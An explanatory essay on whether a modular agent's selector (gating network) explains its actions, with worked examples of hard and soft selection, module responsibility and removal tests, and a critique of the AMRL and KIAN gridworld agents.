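# Does the choice of module explain what an agent does? Reading the selector in modular agents and networks

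## What a selector is, and what it would take for its choice to explain an action

A modular agent is a computer-controlled agent with several components that can each steer it, and a selector that determines which one does so at a given moment. A household robot, for example, might have a door-opening skill trained only on doors, a short list of safety rules, including one against driving towards a staircase, and a general policy, learned by trial and error, for everything else. Suppose the robot stops at a closed door and pushes down the handle, and its log shows that the door skill was in control. A natural explanation is that the robot opened the door because it had selected the door skill. This may be right, but it may also leave out most of what happened or name a cause that made no difference.

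### Policies, modules and selectors

Many modular agents come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores for its own actions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation the agent can meet. A very simple policy is "If the door is shut, push the handle; if it is open, drive through." An action probability is the number between 0 and 1 that a policy gives to an available action in a given situation, and the probabilities of all the available actions sum to one. If a policy gives "push the handle" a probability of 0.7, the agent will push it about seven times out of ten in that situation.

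A neural network trained from reward is a mathematical function that turns a description of the situation into action probabilities, using many adjustable numbers. The agent acts and receives a score (the reward) for what happens. Training then shifts the numbers so that actions with better long-run scores become more probable. Nobody writes down a reason for any action during this process, so people look for reasons in the architecture.

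A module is a component that the agent can select. It returns either a preference among actions or an intermediate result for other components to use. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf and Musolesi, 2023) describes an agent much like the household robot. Its modules contain hand-written rules, a skill for unlocking doors, a database of past episodes and a policy that keeps learning. Each module returns probabilities over actions, whatever it contains.

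The selector is the learned component that picks or weights modules for a given input. It is also called a gating network, arbitrator or router, and in language models the modules are called experts. For each input, the selector gives every module a number called the selection weight, and these weights normally sum to one.

Under hard selection, the system uses only the chosen module or a small chosen set. Under soft selection, every module contributes in proportion to its weight, so the robot might draw its next action from a blend of 80 per cent door skill and 20 per cent general policy. The choice between the two is mostly an engineering matter. In *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) note that soft selection suits ordinary training methods but wastes computation because every module has to run every time. Hard selection saves that computation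 and favours specialisation, but it requires approximations during training.

### From competing experts to language models

The idea took its lasting form in 1991, when Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues proposed a system of many separate networks, called experts, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. Each expert learns to handle part of the training cases, and a gating network selects the expert for each case. The design addresses a problem with using a single network to learn several subtasks at once: it tends to learn slowly and generalise badly because the subtasks interfere with one another.

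Their main change to earlier designs affects whether anyone can read such a system. Earlier versions blended the experts' outputs and measured the error of the blend. Suppose the right output is 10 and two equally weighted experts return 14 and 6. The blend is exactly 10, so the error is zero, although each expert is wrong by 4. An expert trained this way learns to cancel whatever error the others leave, so its output means little by itself. Jacobs and colleagues instead compared each expert's output with the target separately and averaged the squared errors, which gives 16 in the same example. (Their simulations used a logarithmic variant of this measure, which performed better.) When experts are compared separately, each has to produce the whole answer, and the system tends to devote a single expert to each case.

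"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" reports a test on four vowels spoken by 75 people. Each expert could only draw one straight line across a plot of two sound frequencies. Some experts specialised in one pair of similar vowels and others in the other pair. In every run with four or eight experts, the selector ended up giving practically zero weight to all but two or three. The mixtures and ordinary networks both classified 90 per cent of the test cases correctly, but the mixtures needed only about half as many passes through the training data. Anyone could see what an expert did by looking at its line, which is rarely possible in later systems.

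Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, applied the same design to a simulated two-joint robot arm that had to move payloads of different mass along a set path. The gating network received a label for each payload but not its mass. After training, different experts among the six controlled the arm for light, medium and heavy payloads. Singh (1992), in *Transfer of Learning by Composing Solutions of Elemental Sequential Tasks*, then applied the gating network to reinforcement learning. His simulated robot learned to reach three places in a small room and to combine those visits into sequences, with a gating module that picked one learned module at each step. Singh gives opening a door as an everyday example of a subtask that recurs in many larger tasks.

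In later modular reinforcement learning, the modules often stand for goals that compete at the same moment. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses a rabbit in a grid world, with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. Older agents of this type added up the modules' scores for each action, so a module with a larger reward scale could outweigh the others. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, an agent of the older type did worse. Their own agent has an arbitrator that learns, from a separate reward, which module should act in which state, and the same change did not hurt its performance.

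Networks for text also use selection. In *Modular Networks*, Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018) trained a language model whose controller picks one or three modules, out of five or fifteen, at each word. Some modules came to be used in recognisable contexts, such as numerals, the beginning of a sentence or the word "the". The large mixture-of-experts language models that Pfeiffer and colleagues survey use selection chiefly for scale. A router sends each piece of input to a few of many experts, so the model can hold far more parameters without a matching rise in computation. The router also weights the experts it picks, so selection is soft among those experts but hard in excluding the others.

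Over these three decades, modules stopped being labelled by function. The robot's door skill has a known function before the selector ever uses it, whereas an expert in a language model starts with only a number, and researchers have to find out what its function is, if it has one. Pfeiffer and colleagues attribute this to learned routing itself, because when the selector and the modules train together, no one knows at the outset what each module will specialise in.

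### What "why did it do that?" can mean

The robot pushes down the handle, and its owner asks why. The question can mean at least three things:

1. Which module produced the action?
2. Why did the selector choose that module?
3. Why did the module propose that action?

The selector's output bears directly only on the first question, which modules produced the action. Under hard selection of a single module, it settles that question completely, because only the door skill contributed to the push. Under soft selection, several modules can each contribute a share, but the weights alone do not determine those shares, because a module with a large weight may have had no particular preference for the handle. The weights can also omit some influences entirely. Wolf and Musolesi describe an optional mechanism in which the safety rules remove forbidden actions after the selector has run. A rule can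 then determine what the agent does even though the rule module's selection weight stays close to zero.

Answering the second question requires explaining the selection weight. In the rabbit's case, the weight depends on the arbitrator's own reward, which is 1 for finding food, 0.5 for a step that only avoids the wolf, and 0 for meeting the wolf. With different reward values, the arbitrator might send the rabbit after the food from the same square, even with both modules unchanged. A record that the wolf module was in control doesn't include these values or show how they affected the choice.

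A selector's input at least limits the possible reasons for its choice. The robot arm's gating network received only the payload's label, so the arm's position cannot have been the reason for choosing an expert. Nowlan and Hinton (1990) found in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* that the input to the gating network strongly influences how the system divides up a task. Two selectors over the same kinds of module may therefore divide the same problem differently if their inputs differ. The household robot's selector probably receives everything the cameras capture, so its input rules out very few reasons.

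The third question concerns what happens inside the module. If the module is a rule, one can read the rule. If it is a skill that a neural network learned from reward, the answer is as hard to find as for any other network, and calling the module a "skill" does not help. Wolf and Musolesi write that, if the modules are interpretable, analyzing the selector's outputs is enough to gain insight into the agent's actions. That condition assumes an answer to the third question and leaves the second one open. Their own agent meets the condition only in part. Its rules are interpretable, but its unlock skill and general policy were both learned from reward.

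### Faithful and plausible explanations

An incomplete explanation can still be a good one. The more serious worry is an explanation that convinces people without being true of the system. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the system arrived at its output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

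Their worst case is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but inaccurate explanation of how the program reached it. They also invent a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system would make better decisions, because the sensible-looking explanations go with the correct answers. But the highlighted words played no part in producing the answers, so an explanation's usefulness is not evidence that it is faithful.

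Selector outputs carry the same risk, because much of their persuasiveness comes from the names of the modules. "The door skill was chosen" sounds right to anyone who sees a robot standing at a door. If the skill were renamed "module 3", the robot would behave exactly as before, but the explanation would lose most of its plausibility.

A selector's weights enter the computation, whereas a text generator trained to imitate human explanations may have no connection with the decision. This is some reason to be less suspicious of the selector, but Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. They point to attention weights, the numbers that set how much weight a text model gives each word it reads. These also enter the computation, yet the experiments reviewed in *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) cast doubt on them as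 explanations. A panel of human judges cannot settle the matter either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people already understood how the model works, they would not need the explanation, so the judges' approval measures only its plausibility.

### Three tests for a selector's choice

The remaining step is to examine the system itself. For a sentence like "it opened the door because the door skill was chosen", this means finding out three things.

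A module's name is a hypothesis about what the module does across many situations. The name may come from the designer, who trained the door skill on doors, or from a researcher who looked at a finished network and saw that one expert handled the heavy payloads. A researcher can test the hypothesis by running the module by itself, on doors and on other objects, and comparing its output with the supposed job. There is some reason for caution with learned selectors. In an experiment on synthetic data that Pfeiffer and colleagues report, modules specialised less under learned selection than under a fixed assignment of tasks to modules, and the gap grew with the number of tasks.

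Testing whether another choice would have changed the behaviour requires an intervention, which means changing a part of the system and measuring what happens to the output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar test for explanations that rank parts of an input, in which erasing the highest-ranked parts should change the decision and erasing the lowest-ranked parts should not. With modules, one can remove the door skill, or force the selector to hand control to the general policy, and see whether the agent still pushes the handle down. If the general policy pushes it down too, the log entry still correctly records which module acted, but the "because" is doubtful, since the choice made no difference to that action. The test may need to cover more than a single step, because the general policy could push the handle and then fail to drive through the doorway, in which case the choice mattered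 a few seconds later.

A selector's choice may itself be hard to understand. In Wolf and Musolesi's agent the selector is a neural network, so an explanation that stops at its output leaves the choice opaque. A selector that one can inspect in full may not be much better. The arbitrator for the rabbit can be a plain table, but with two modules and 15,625 possible arrangements of rabbit, wolf and food, the table has 31,250 entries. To understand the choice, one needs a pattern that is shorter than the table and still predicts the choice. In the pattern Simpkins and Isbell offer, the wolf module acts when the wolf is close, and the food module acts when the wolf is far away. One can check such a pattern by counting the states in which it holds.

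An explanation can pass each of these tests to a degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, because any explanation simplifies the system and so departs from it somewhere. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. For example, a door skill may work as its name suggests on hinged doors but do something quite different at sliding ones. In a house where only the wardrobe has a sliding door, the log entry would then be misleading at the wardrobe but a fair explanation elsewhere.

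## Hard and soft selection worked through on one decision

This invented example shows how much a reader can infer about an action from a selection weight. An agent in a grid world stands in front of a closed door and can either toggle the door, which opens it, or wait. Its three modules are a skill for unlocking doors, a policy that it is still learning from reward, and a set of hand-written rules. In this situation the selector gives the skill a weight of 0.5, the learned policy 0.3 and the rules 0.2.

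The skill, trained on locked doors, gives "toggle" a probability of only 0.2 at this unlocked door. The learned policy gives it 0.9. Three rules apply, of which one favours toggling and two favour waiting. The rule module averages them, as the one in Wolf and Musolesi's agent does, and gives "toggle" a probability of 1/3.

### Two rules, one set of probabilities

Under hard selection, the agent draws one module at random and then draws an action from that module alone. If s is the situation, a the action and M the module:

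draw M with probability w_M(s), then draw a with probability π_M(a|s)

Here w_M(s) is the selection weight of module M in situation s, and π_M(a|s) is the probability that M gives to action a. Under soft selection, the agent first blends the probabilities of all its modules and then draws the action from the blend:

π(a|s) = w₁(s) π₁(a|s) + w₂(s) π₂(a|s) + … + wₙ(s) πₙ(a|s)

For "toggle" the sum is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1/3, or 0.437.

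If an agent with hard selection comes to the same door a thousand times, on average it draws the skill 500 times and toggles 100 times. It draws the learned policy 300 times and toggles 270 times, and it draws the rules 200 times and toggles about 67 times. That makes 437 toggles in a thousand, the same probability as before. An observer who saw only the actions could not tell whether the agent was using hard or soft selection.

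Peng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in their paper on *MCP*, a method for controlling simulated characters, describe sampling from a weighted sum of policies by drawing a module and then an action from it. They count this as a limitation, because only one module can shape the action at each step. Chiu, Tuan and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Attention-Based Multi-Policy Fusion for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use one weighted sum in both ways. When the agent has a short list of actions, it draws from the blend. When the action is a continuous quantity, such as a movement of a robot arm, it draws one policy and acts on that, to preserve the information in each policy. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, averaging their movements could steer the agent straight into it.

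The two rules match only if the agent draws modules in proportion to their weights. An agent that always used the module with the largest weight would use the skill every time and toggle with a probability of 0.2. The rules also match only if the weights and modules are already fixed, because training under one rule can produce different weights from training under the other. Wolf and Musolesi's hard and soft agents ended up performing differently.

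### Weight, responsibility and the effect of removal

The skill has the largest weight, and its name fits the scene, so "it opened the door because the unlock skill was in charge" is a very plausible explanation. The sum does not support it. Of the 0.437, the skill supplied 0.100 and the learned policy 0.270. A module's responsibility for an action is its share of the action's probability, its own term divided by the whole sum:

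responsibility of module i = wᵢ(s) πᵢ(a|s) / π(a|s)

| Module | Selection weight | Probability of "toggle" | Responsibility for "toggle" | Probability of "toggle" without this module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Learned policy | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Rules | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

Over the thousand visits, the hard agent toggled about 437 times, and the learned policy was acting on 270 of those occasions, or 62 per cent. That percentage is the learned policy's responsibility for toggling. A selection weight is the probability that a module will act, before the action is known, and responsibility is the probability that it did act, once the action is known. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, apply the same formula to predicting the next word of a text and call the weight a "prior", the usual statistical term for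 a probability held before seeing the evidence.

Responsibility also affects training. Wolf and Musolesi derive the training update for soft selection, and rearranging their formula slightly shows that the learned policy gets the update it would have got by acting alone, multiplied by its responsibility. If toggling turns out well here, the learned policy moves 62 per cent as far towards toggling as it would have without the other modules.

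The last column of the table comes from an intervention that deletes one module and scales up the remaining weights until they sum to one. (Many selectors end in a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers summing to one, and deleting a score from a softmax rescales the others in this way.) Without the learned policy, the probability of toggling falls from 0.437 to 0.24. Without the skill, it rises to 0.67, although the skill contributed almost a quarter of the original 0.437.

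Removing the skill makes toggling more likely because the skill's weight goes to the other two modules, which were both more likely to toggle. If a module has weight w and gives the action probability p, and the blend gives it probability π, removing the module changes the action's probability by w(π − p)/(1 − w). The probability therefore rises whenever p is smaller than π. Responsibility can't be negative, so only the intervention can show that a module was making an action less likely.

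### What a record of the choice adds

With hard selection, the agent can log which module acted. For any single toggle, this log is better evidence than a responsibility, which is only a probability.

In about 100 of the 437 toggles, the log entry reads "skill". The entry correctly identifies the module that produced the toggle, but the selector's choice of the skill doesn't explain why the agent toggled. Choosing the skill made toggling less likely than any other choice would have, since the skill toggles with a probability of 1/5, the rules with 1/3 and the learned policy with 0.9.

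The log also doesn't show when the choice of module made no difference, as with the household robot whose general policy would have pushed the handle too. Judging how much a choice mattered therefore requires the probabilities that the other modules assign to the same action. A system that runs only the chosen module never calculates them. Wolf and Musolesi's agent collects every module's preferences before it selects one, so it could log them all with little overhead.

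The choice itself depends partly on chance, through a procedure that exists for the sake of training. A neural network learns by small changes to its numbers, guided by the gradient, which measures how the result would respond to each change. A hard choice gives no such guidance. As Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues explain, a tiny change to the selector leaves the chosen module the same, so the gradient is zero. One remedy is to treat the choice as an action and make it more probable when the reward is good. Another, Gumbel-softmax sampling, comes from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Wolf and Musolesi use it for their hard selector. It works as follows:

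1. Take the logarithm of each selection weight.
2. For each module, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and add −log(−log u) to its logarithm. This added noise follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
3. Choose the module with the largest total.
4. For training, divide the totals by a number called the temperature and put them through a softmax, which gives a soft version of the same choice.

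The first three steps select each module with a probability exactly equal to its weight. Suppose the random numbers at the door are 0.3 for the skill, 0.6 for the learned policy and 0.5 for the rules. The totals are then −0.88, −0.53 and −1.24. The learned policy has the highest total, so it acts, even though the skill has a larger weight. At a temperature of 1, the soft version of this choice gives 0.32 to the skill, 0.45 to the learned policy and 0.22 to the rules. At a temperature of 0.1, it gives them 0.03, 0.97 and almost 0. These soft values change smoothly with the selection weights, so they have a useful gradient.

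According to Jang and colleagues, low temperatures bring the soft version close to a real choice but make the gradients erratic, while high temperatures give steadier gradients but something less like a choice. They usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Wolf and Musolesi kept the temperature at 1, and found in a separate test on a small door-and-key task that values around 3 worked best. The technique is still in use, for example in *Moment Matters* (2026), which applies it to yes-or-no choices in a method for discovering causal graphs.

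Wolf and Musolesi use a version that Jang and colleagues call "straight-through". The agent acts on the hard choice, and the training step uses the gradient of the soft one. At the door, the learned policy would have complete control of the action, but the selector's update would be calculated as if it had 45 per cent. The log is still accurate, because only one module acted, but the method affects the explanation of why the selector chose that module. In the draw above, the learned policy acted because of the random numbers, so it would be wrong to explain the choice by saying that the selector preferred it.

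### When several sets of weights fit the same behaviour

Anyone with access to a running agent can read its selection weights directly, but reading them does not show whether the agent's behaviour depends on those particular weights.

In the simplest case, two modules give the same probabilities in some situation, so weight can move from one to the other without affecting the action. Wolf and Musolesi deliberately created this case when they tested their agent with up to five extra modules, each of which gave every action an equal probability. The total weight on these modules determines how randomly the agent acts, but how that total is divided among them has no effect.

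Weights can be interchangeable even if no two modules agree. In the invented example, each of the following sets gives "toggle" a probability of 0.437:

| Skill | Learned policy | Rules | Module with the largest responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | Learned policy (0.62) |
| 0.000 | 0.182 | 0.818 | Rules (0.62) |
| 0.662 | 0.338 | 0.000 | Learned policy (0.70) |

The weight of the skill can be anything from zero to about two thirds. Responsibilities change with the weights, so they can't determine which module is the main source of the toggle. For the same behaviour, it is the learned policy under one set of weights and the rules under another.

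The behaviour at the door does not determine the three weights because there are only two equations. One comes from the probability of toggling, which also fixes the probability of waiting. The other is that the weights sum to one. In general, the action probabilities and the sum together give at most as many equations as there are actions, so they cannot determine the weights of an agent with more modules than actions. Wolf and Musolesi's tasks have seven actions, and their largest agent has nine modules. With fewer modules the weights may still be undetermined, for example if one module's probabilities are a weighted average of the others'.

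Weights cannot be negative, but this generally does not rule out other sets of weights that give the same output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves this for the attention weights of text models, which also multiply a set of vectors (lists of numbers) before the results are added up. If there are sufficiently more weights than numbers in each vector, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. A softmax never returns exactly zero, so every weight can decrease a little without becoming negative. The exception is a selector that puts all its weight on one module. If the skill had a weight of 1, the probability of toggling would be 0.2, and no other blend of these modules gives a probability that low.

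Brunner and colleagues also suggest fixing this by subtracting the part of the weights that cancels out and reading only the remainder. They tried this on BERT, a text model whose attention heads work with vectors of 64 numbers. The remainder was identical to the original weights for texts shorter than 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and resembled them less as the texts got longer. The remainder may contain negative numbers and need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that keeps the sum at one. For the door, the subtraction gives 0.37 for the skill, 0.27 for the learned policy and 0.35 for the rules. This picks one set of weights out of many, but the set is no closer to what the agent computed, because the agent used 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

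A fair objection is that an alternative set of weights may exist on paper even though the system could not produce it. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts alternative attention weights only if the model's own computation can generate them. The same applies to a selector. Wolf and Musolesi's selector is one small network used in every situation, so a change to it that made no difference at this door might well make one a step later, where the modules disagree in another way. A pattern of weights that holds across many situations is therefore better evidence than the weights at any single step. Still, the reward depends only on what the agent does, so if two sets of weights lead to the same behaviour everywhere, the reward does not favour learning one over the other.

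### Mixing before the last step

So far, the modules have returned action probabilities, and the agent has mixed them at the end. In many networks, the modules instead return hidden activations, which are intermediate numbers that later layers process. The network still multiplies each module's output by its weight and adds up the results, but the probability of the final action is no longer a sum with one term per module.

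Yang and colleagues compare the two arrangements in a language model. In one, every component produces its own probabilities for the next word, and the model averages them. In the other, the model averages the components' vectors and converts the result into probabilities once. They point out that the second arrangement is equivalent to an ordinary single-component model. The final step receives only the combined vector, which doesn't show how much each component contributed.

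Averaging before a softmax amounts to multiplying the modules' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescaling the products to sum to one. At the door, "toggle" gets 0.2^0.5 × 0.9^0.3 × (1/3)^0.2, or 0.348, and "wait" similarly gets 0.413. After rescaling, the probability of toggling is 0.457. This is close to the earlier 0.437, but it is no longer a sum, so no part of it can be attributed to the learned policy. With only two actions, the logarithm of the odds still splits into three terms: −0.69 for the skill, +0.66 for the learned policy and −0.14 for the rules. These terms measure how much each module raises or lowers the log odds of toggling, not its share of the probability.

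Peng and colleagues multiply the modules' probabilities so that several modules can shape one movement. Each module proposes a value for every joint, along with a variance that measures how widely its proposals scatter. A module's influence on a joint depends on both its weight and its variance, and a smaller variance gives it more influence. Suppose two modules with equal weights propose angles of 10 and 40 degrees for a knee, with variances of 1 and 4. The result is 16 degrees, whereas a plain average would be 25. At the elbow the variances may be reversed, so the same two weights would give the other module more influence.

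Later layers can stop the modules' shares of the output from adding up to 100 per cent. Suppose that two modules, each with a weight of 0.5, return 6 and 2 for some hidden activation, so they contribute 3 and 1 to a total of 4. The next layer passes on only the amount by which the total exceeds 3, which is 1. Removing the larger contribution leaves a total of 1, and removing the smaller leaves 3, so in either case the layer passes on nothing. Each module therefore appears to be responsible for the whole output, and the two shares add up to 200 per cent. Mixture-of-experts language models also take a weighted sum of the outputs of their few selected experts, usually in many successive layers.

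## A gridworld agent that combines rules, a skill and a learned policy

The invented agent at the door is a simplified version of a real one, Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning (AMRL). Wolf and Musolesi first described AMRL in 2023, and the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research published the paper in November 2025. They use a plot of selection weights to support a claim about what a reader can learn from the selector, so we can check how well the plot supports it.

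### Four modules and a small selector

AMRL acts in Minigrid, a collection of small worlds made of square cells. The agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of cells and has seven actions, such as turning, moving forward and picking something up. In the DoorKey task, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal cell. In Lava Crossing, it has to cross streams of lava through openings one cell wide, and stepping into the lava ends the attempt. The Empty task has only a room and a goal. The reward is close to 1 if the agent reaches the goal quickly and 0 if it never reaches it.

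In the main experiments the agent has four modules:

- The rule module contains six hand-written rules. Four tell the agent to go to a key, ball, door or goal in view, and to pick up the key or ball or open the door if it can. The other two tell it not to move forward when lava or a wall is in front of it.
- The retrieval module contains recordings of an agent that had learned to cross an empty five-by-five room. It looks up the recorded situations most similar to the present one and bases its preferences on them.
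- The skill module is a neural network that learned the Unlock task beforehand, in which an agent fetches a key and opens a locked door.
- The dynamic module is a neural policy that starts untrained and learns during the task itself.

The selector is a small neural network that turns the agent's view into four weights. It shares its image-processing layers with the dynamic module and with the critic, which predicts future reward. A change to these layers that improves the dynamic module can therefore also alter the four weights. The agent has 19,644 trainable numbers, only 260 more than an ordinary agent without modules.

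Wolf and Musolesi train the selector and the dynamic module together and keep the other modules fixed. They use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes an action more probable if it turned out better than the critic predicted. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

For a selector that ends in a softmax, their update formula moves each module's score in proportion to its responsibility minus its weight after an action that turned out well. At the invented door, the learned policy had a responsibility of 0.62 and a weight of 0.3, so a successful toggle would raise its score by 0.32 units and lower the skill's by 0.27 and the rules' by 0.05. A module therefore gains weight during training if it gives the successful actions a higher probability than the blend does. This partly explains why the selector favours a module, but not which features of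 the view the selector responds to.

### Ten agents in the same episode

Wolf and Musolesi argue that the selector's outputs are enough to gain insight into the agent's actions if the modules are interpretable. In support, they observe that rules and skills are inherently more interpretable than a policy that a network learns on the fly, and that an agent will usually have fewer modules than actions.

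They trained ten agents on the eight-by-eight version of DoorKey, each from a different random starting point (a "seed"), then ran all ten through the same episode and plotted the average selection weights at each step. On average, the agents picked up the key with their 6th action and unlocked the door with their 11th. The agents relied on the unlock skill first, and the weight shifted to the dynamic module after the door opened.

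This is the order we would hope for, because the skill's training task ended at the opened door and taught it nothing about the walk to the goal. The selector was not programmed to switch at that point and could have learned to do something else. A reader can also learn much more from the plot than from the competing designs. An ordinary PPO agent has no modules to weigh. KoGuN, another agent in the comparison, feeds the modules' suggestions and the view into a neural network that returns an action, so it has no weight for each module, whereas every action probability in AMRL is a sum of four terms. Anyone can read the six rules in a minute.

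### Reading the plot more closely

The plot explains much less after the 11th action. If someone asks why the agent turned left on its way to the goal, the plot shows only that the dynamic module had most of the weight. That module is an ordinary neural policy, so the assumption that the modules are interpretable fails for this part of the episode. The skill is also a neural network, but at least its training task is known.

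In Lava Crossing with one stream, the trained agent relies almost entirely on the dynamic module, so the selector explains very little. The agent still benefited from its other modules. Its average reward was 0.90, against 0.62 for plain PPO, and Wolf and Musolesi consider the rules the only informative module for this task. The rules probably kept the agent out of the lava early in training, which let the dynamic module learn from longer attempts. If so, the rules are part of the reason the agent now avoids lava, even though their weight is close to zero. A selection weight applies to a single step and does not show which modules shaped the others during training.

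The plot also averages over ten agents, and the average may not describe any of them. For example, on the six-by-six DoorKey task, AMRL with hard selection had an average reward of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.285. The same figures would result if nine agents scored 0.93 and one scored 0.03, in which case no agent came near 0.84. Similarly, an average weight of 0.5 on the skill in the plot could come from ten agents that all use 0.5, or from five that use 0.9 and five that use 0.1. The plot's band of two standard deviations shows the spread but not how the agents group. If each agent switches abruptly, but some open the door at the 9th action and others at the 13th, the average will also show a gradual change that happened in none of them.

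Wolf and Musolesi used a single episode because the weights aren't comparable across different starting positions. That is a sensible reason not to average across episodes, but it means the plot covers only one layout. A better test of the pattern would run one agent through many layouts, line up the episodes at the moment the door opens, and count how often the weight moves from the skill to the dynamic module within a step or two.

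More seriously, they did not remove a module from a trained agent to check the reading. At the door, at least two modules probably favor opening it. The skill learned to open doors, and one of the rules is to open a door in view if possible. The dynamic module may have learned to do so too. If the skill's weight went to the rules and the dynamic module, the agent might still open the door, and "because the unlock skill was chosen" would be the wrong explanation for that action.

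The missing test is to delete the skill from a trained agent, as in the invented example, and rerun the episode. Another test could keep the skill in charge after the door opens, to see whether the agent still reaches the goal. AMRL takes about 0.15 milliseconds per decision, so thousands of such runs would take very little computing time.

The experiment closest to an intervention compares agents given better and worse modules. On eight-by-eight DoorKey, agents whose skill and recordings came from a six-by-six DoorKey room reached an average reward of 0.93. With a skill and recordings from a five-by-five DoorKey room, the average was 0.12, and with material from empty rooms and no rules, it was 0.03. Good modules help the agent learn. But the experiment changes several modules at once, before training, so it can't show whether a trained agent needed the skill when it opened the door.

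### Why hard selection did so badly

The exact log that hard selection provides came at a high price on some of AMRL's tasks:

| Task | Soft selection | Hard selection |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, six by six | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DoorKey, eight by eight | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Lava Crossing, one stream | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Lava Crossing, two streams | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Empty | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Wolf and Musolesi attribute the hard selector's poor results to its inability to combine the preferences of several modules, and add that the Gumbel-softmax temperature also matters. The inability to combine preferences can't be the whole explanation, because hard and soft selection give the same action probabilities when the weights and modules are the same. A hard agent with the trained soft agent's weights and modules would also score about 0.94 on average. The difference must therefore arise in training, where the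 hard selector learns from noisy choices and approximate gradients. The temperature test supports this, since performance fell as the temperature approached zero.

This suggests an easy way to get the better log. One could train the agent with soft selection and then, after training, have it sample a single module at each step. The action probabilities would stay the same, and the log would record which module produced each action.

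Hard selection was also more sensitive to useless modules. Wolf and Musolesi added one, three or five "random modules", which have no preference among actions. In Lava Crossing with one stream, the hard agent's reward was 0.86 without random modules, 0.86 with one, 0.21 with three and 0.01 with five, while the soft agent's stayed at about 0.90. But on eight-by-eight DoorKey, the soft agent's reward fell from 0.94 to 0.57 with three random modules and 0.70 with five, mainly because training became slower. This is hard to reconcile with their summary that AMRL reaches near-optimal rewards however many random modules there are.

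Only the total weight on these identical random modules affects what the agent does, and training can't determine how the selector divides that total among them. The selector's update depends on how a module's probability for an action compares with the blend's probability for it, and this comparison is the same for all the random modules. Their individual weights therefore depend on arbitrary factors such as the random initialization.

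### KIAN, which weights policies by attention

Chiu and colleagues built a similar agent, the Knowledge-Inclusive Attention Network (KIAN), which Wolf and Musolesi used as a comparison. KIAN combines its own learned policy with external ones. In Chiu and colleagues' Minigrid experiments, the external policies are short if-else programs, such as one for picking up a key, that can't complete a task on their own.

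KIAN's selector uses attention. Each policy has a "key", a learned list of numbers that is the same in every situation. A network turns the agent's current view into a "query", a list of the same length. The more closely the query points in the direction of a policy's key, the more weight that policy gets. The ratio between two policies' weights doesn't depend on the other keys, so adding or removing other policies doesn't change that ratio.

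A policy can get a high weight because it spreads its probabilities evenly over the actions, even if its suggestions are useless. Chiu and colleagues describe the weight as a prediction of how likely the policy is to suggest a good action. But many training methods add a bonus for entropy, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread, to keep the agent exploring. Chiu and colleagues prove that if training maximises the entropy of the blend, and one policy is far more evenly spread than the others, the weight of that policy approaches 1. PPO usually includes an entropy bonus too, so some of the weight on AMRL's dynamic module may have the same origin.

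To counter this effect, KIAN reshapes the external policies before mixing them. It multiplies each policy's probabilities by a number β, which depends on the situation and the policy, and puts the results through a softmax. In the experiments this helped, particularly on the harder Minigrid tasks, but it makes the weights harder to interpret. For example, if a program assigns a probability of 1 to picking up the key, and there are seven possible actions, reshaping lowers that probability to 0.31 when β is 1 but only to 0.96 when β is 5. With a weight of 0.5, the program then contributes either 0.16 or 0.48 to the action's final probability, and a reader who sees only the weight can't tell which.

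The attention formula also limits the weights. Each policy's score is a cosine, which lies between −1 and 1, so with four policies the softmax can't give any policy a weight above 0.71 or below 0.04. Wolf and Musolesi observed that KIAN's weights in Lava Crossing were slightly more balanced than AMRL's, and the formula may account for some of that balance. It also prevents KIAN from reducing the weight of bad policies to near zero. If five random modules join the original four, the five together keep at least 14 per cent of the total weight. This fits with the fall in KIAN's reward from 0.87 to 0.75 on the one-stream lava task.

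The weights were still useful for finding a fault. KIAN did badly on eight-by-eight DoorKey, and Wolf and Musolesi noticed that it gave too much weight to the retrieval module and too little to the skill. This diagnosis is unproven, but an engineer could test it by shifting some weight from the retrieval module to the skill by hand and checking whether the reward improves.

### When a rule removes an action

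AMRL has one mechanism that supports a much firmer kind of explanation. Under ordinary soft selection, a rule only influences the blend. If the rule module has a weight of 0.2 and gives "forward" a probability of zero in front of lava, the other modules can still make the agent step forward. The optional step that removes forbidden actions afterwards, which Wolf and Musolesi call module prioritisation, closes this gap:

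new probability of action a = Λ_a × π(a|s), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one

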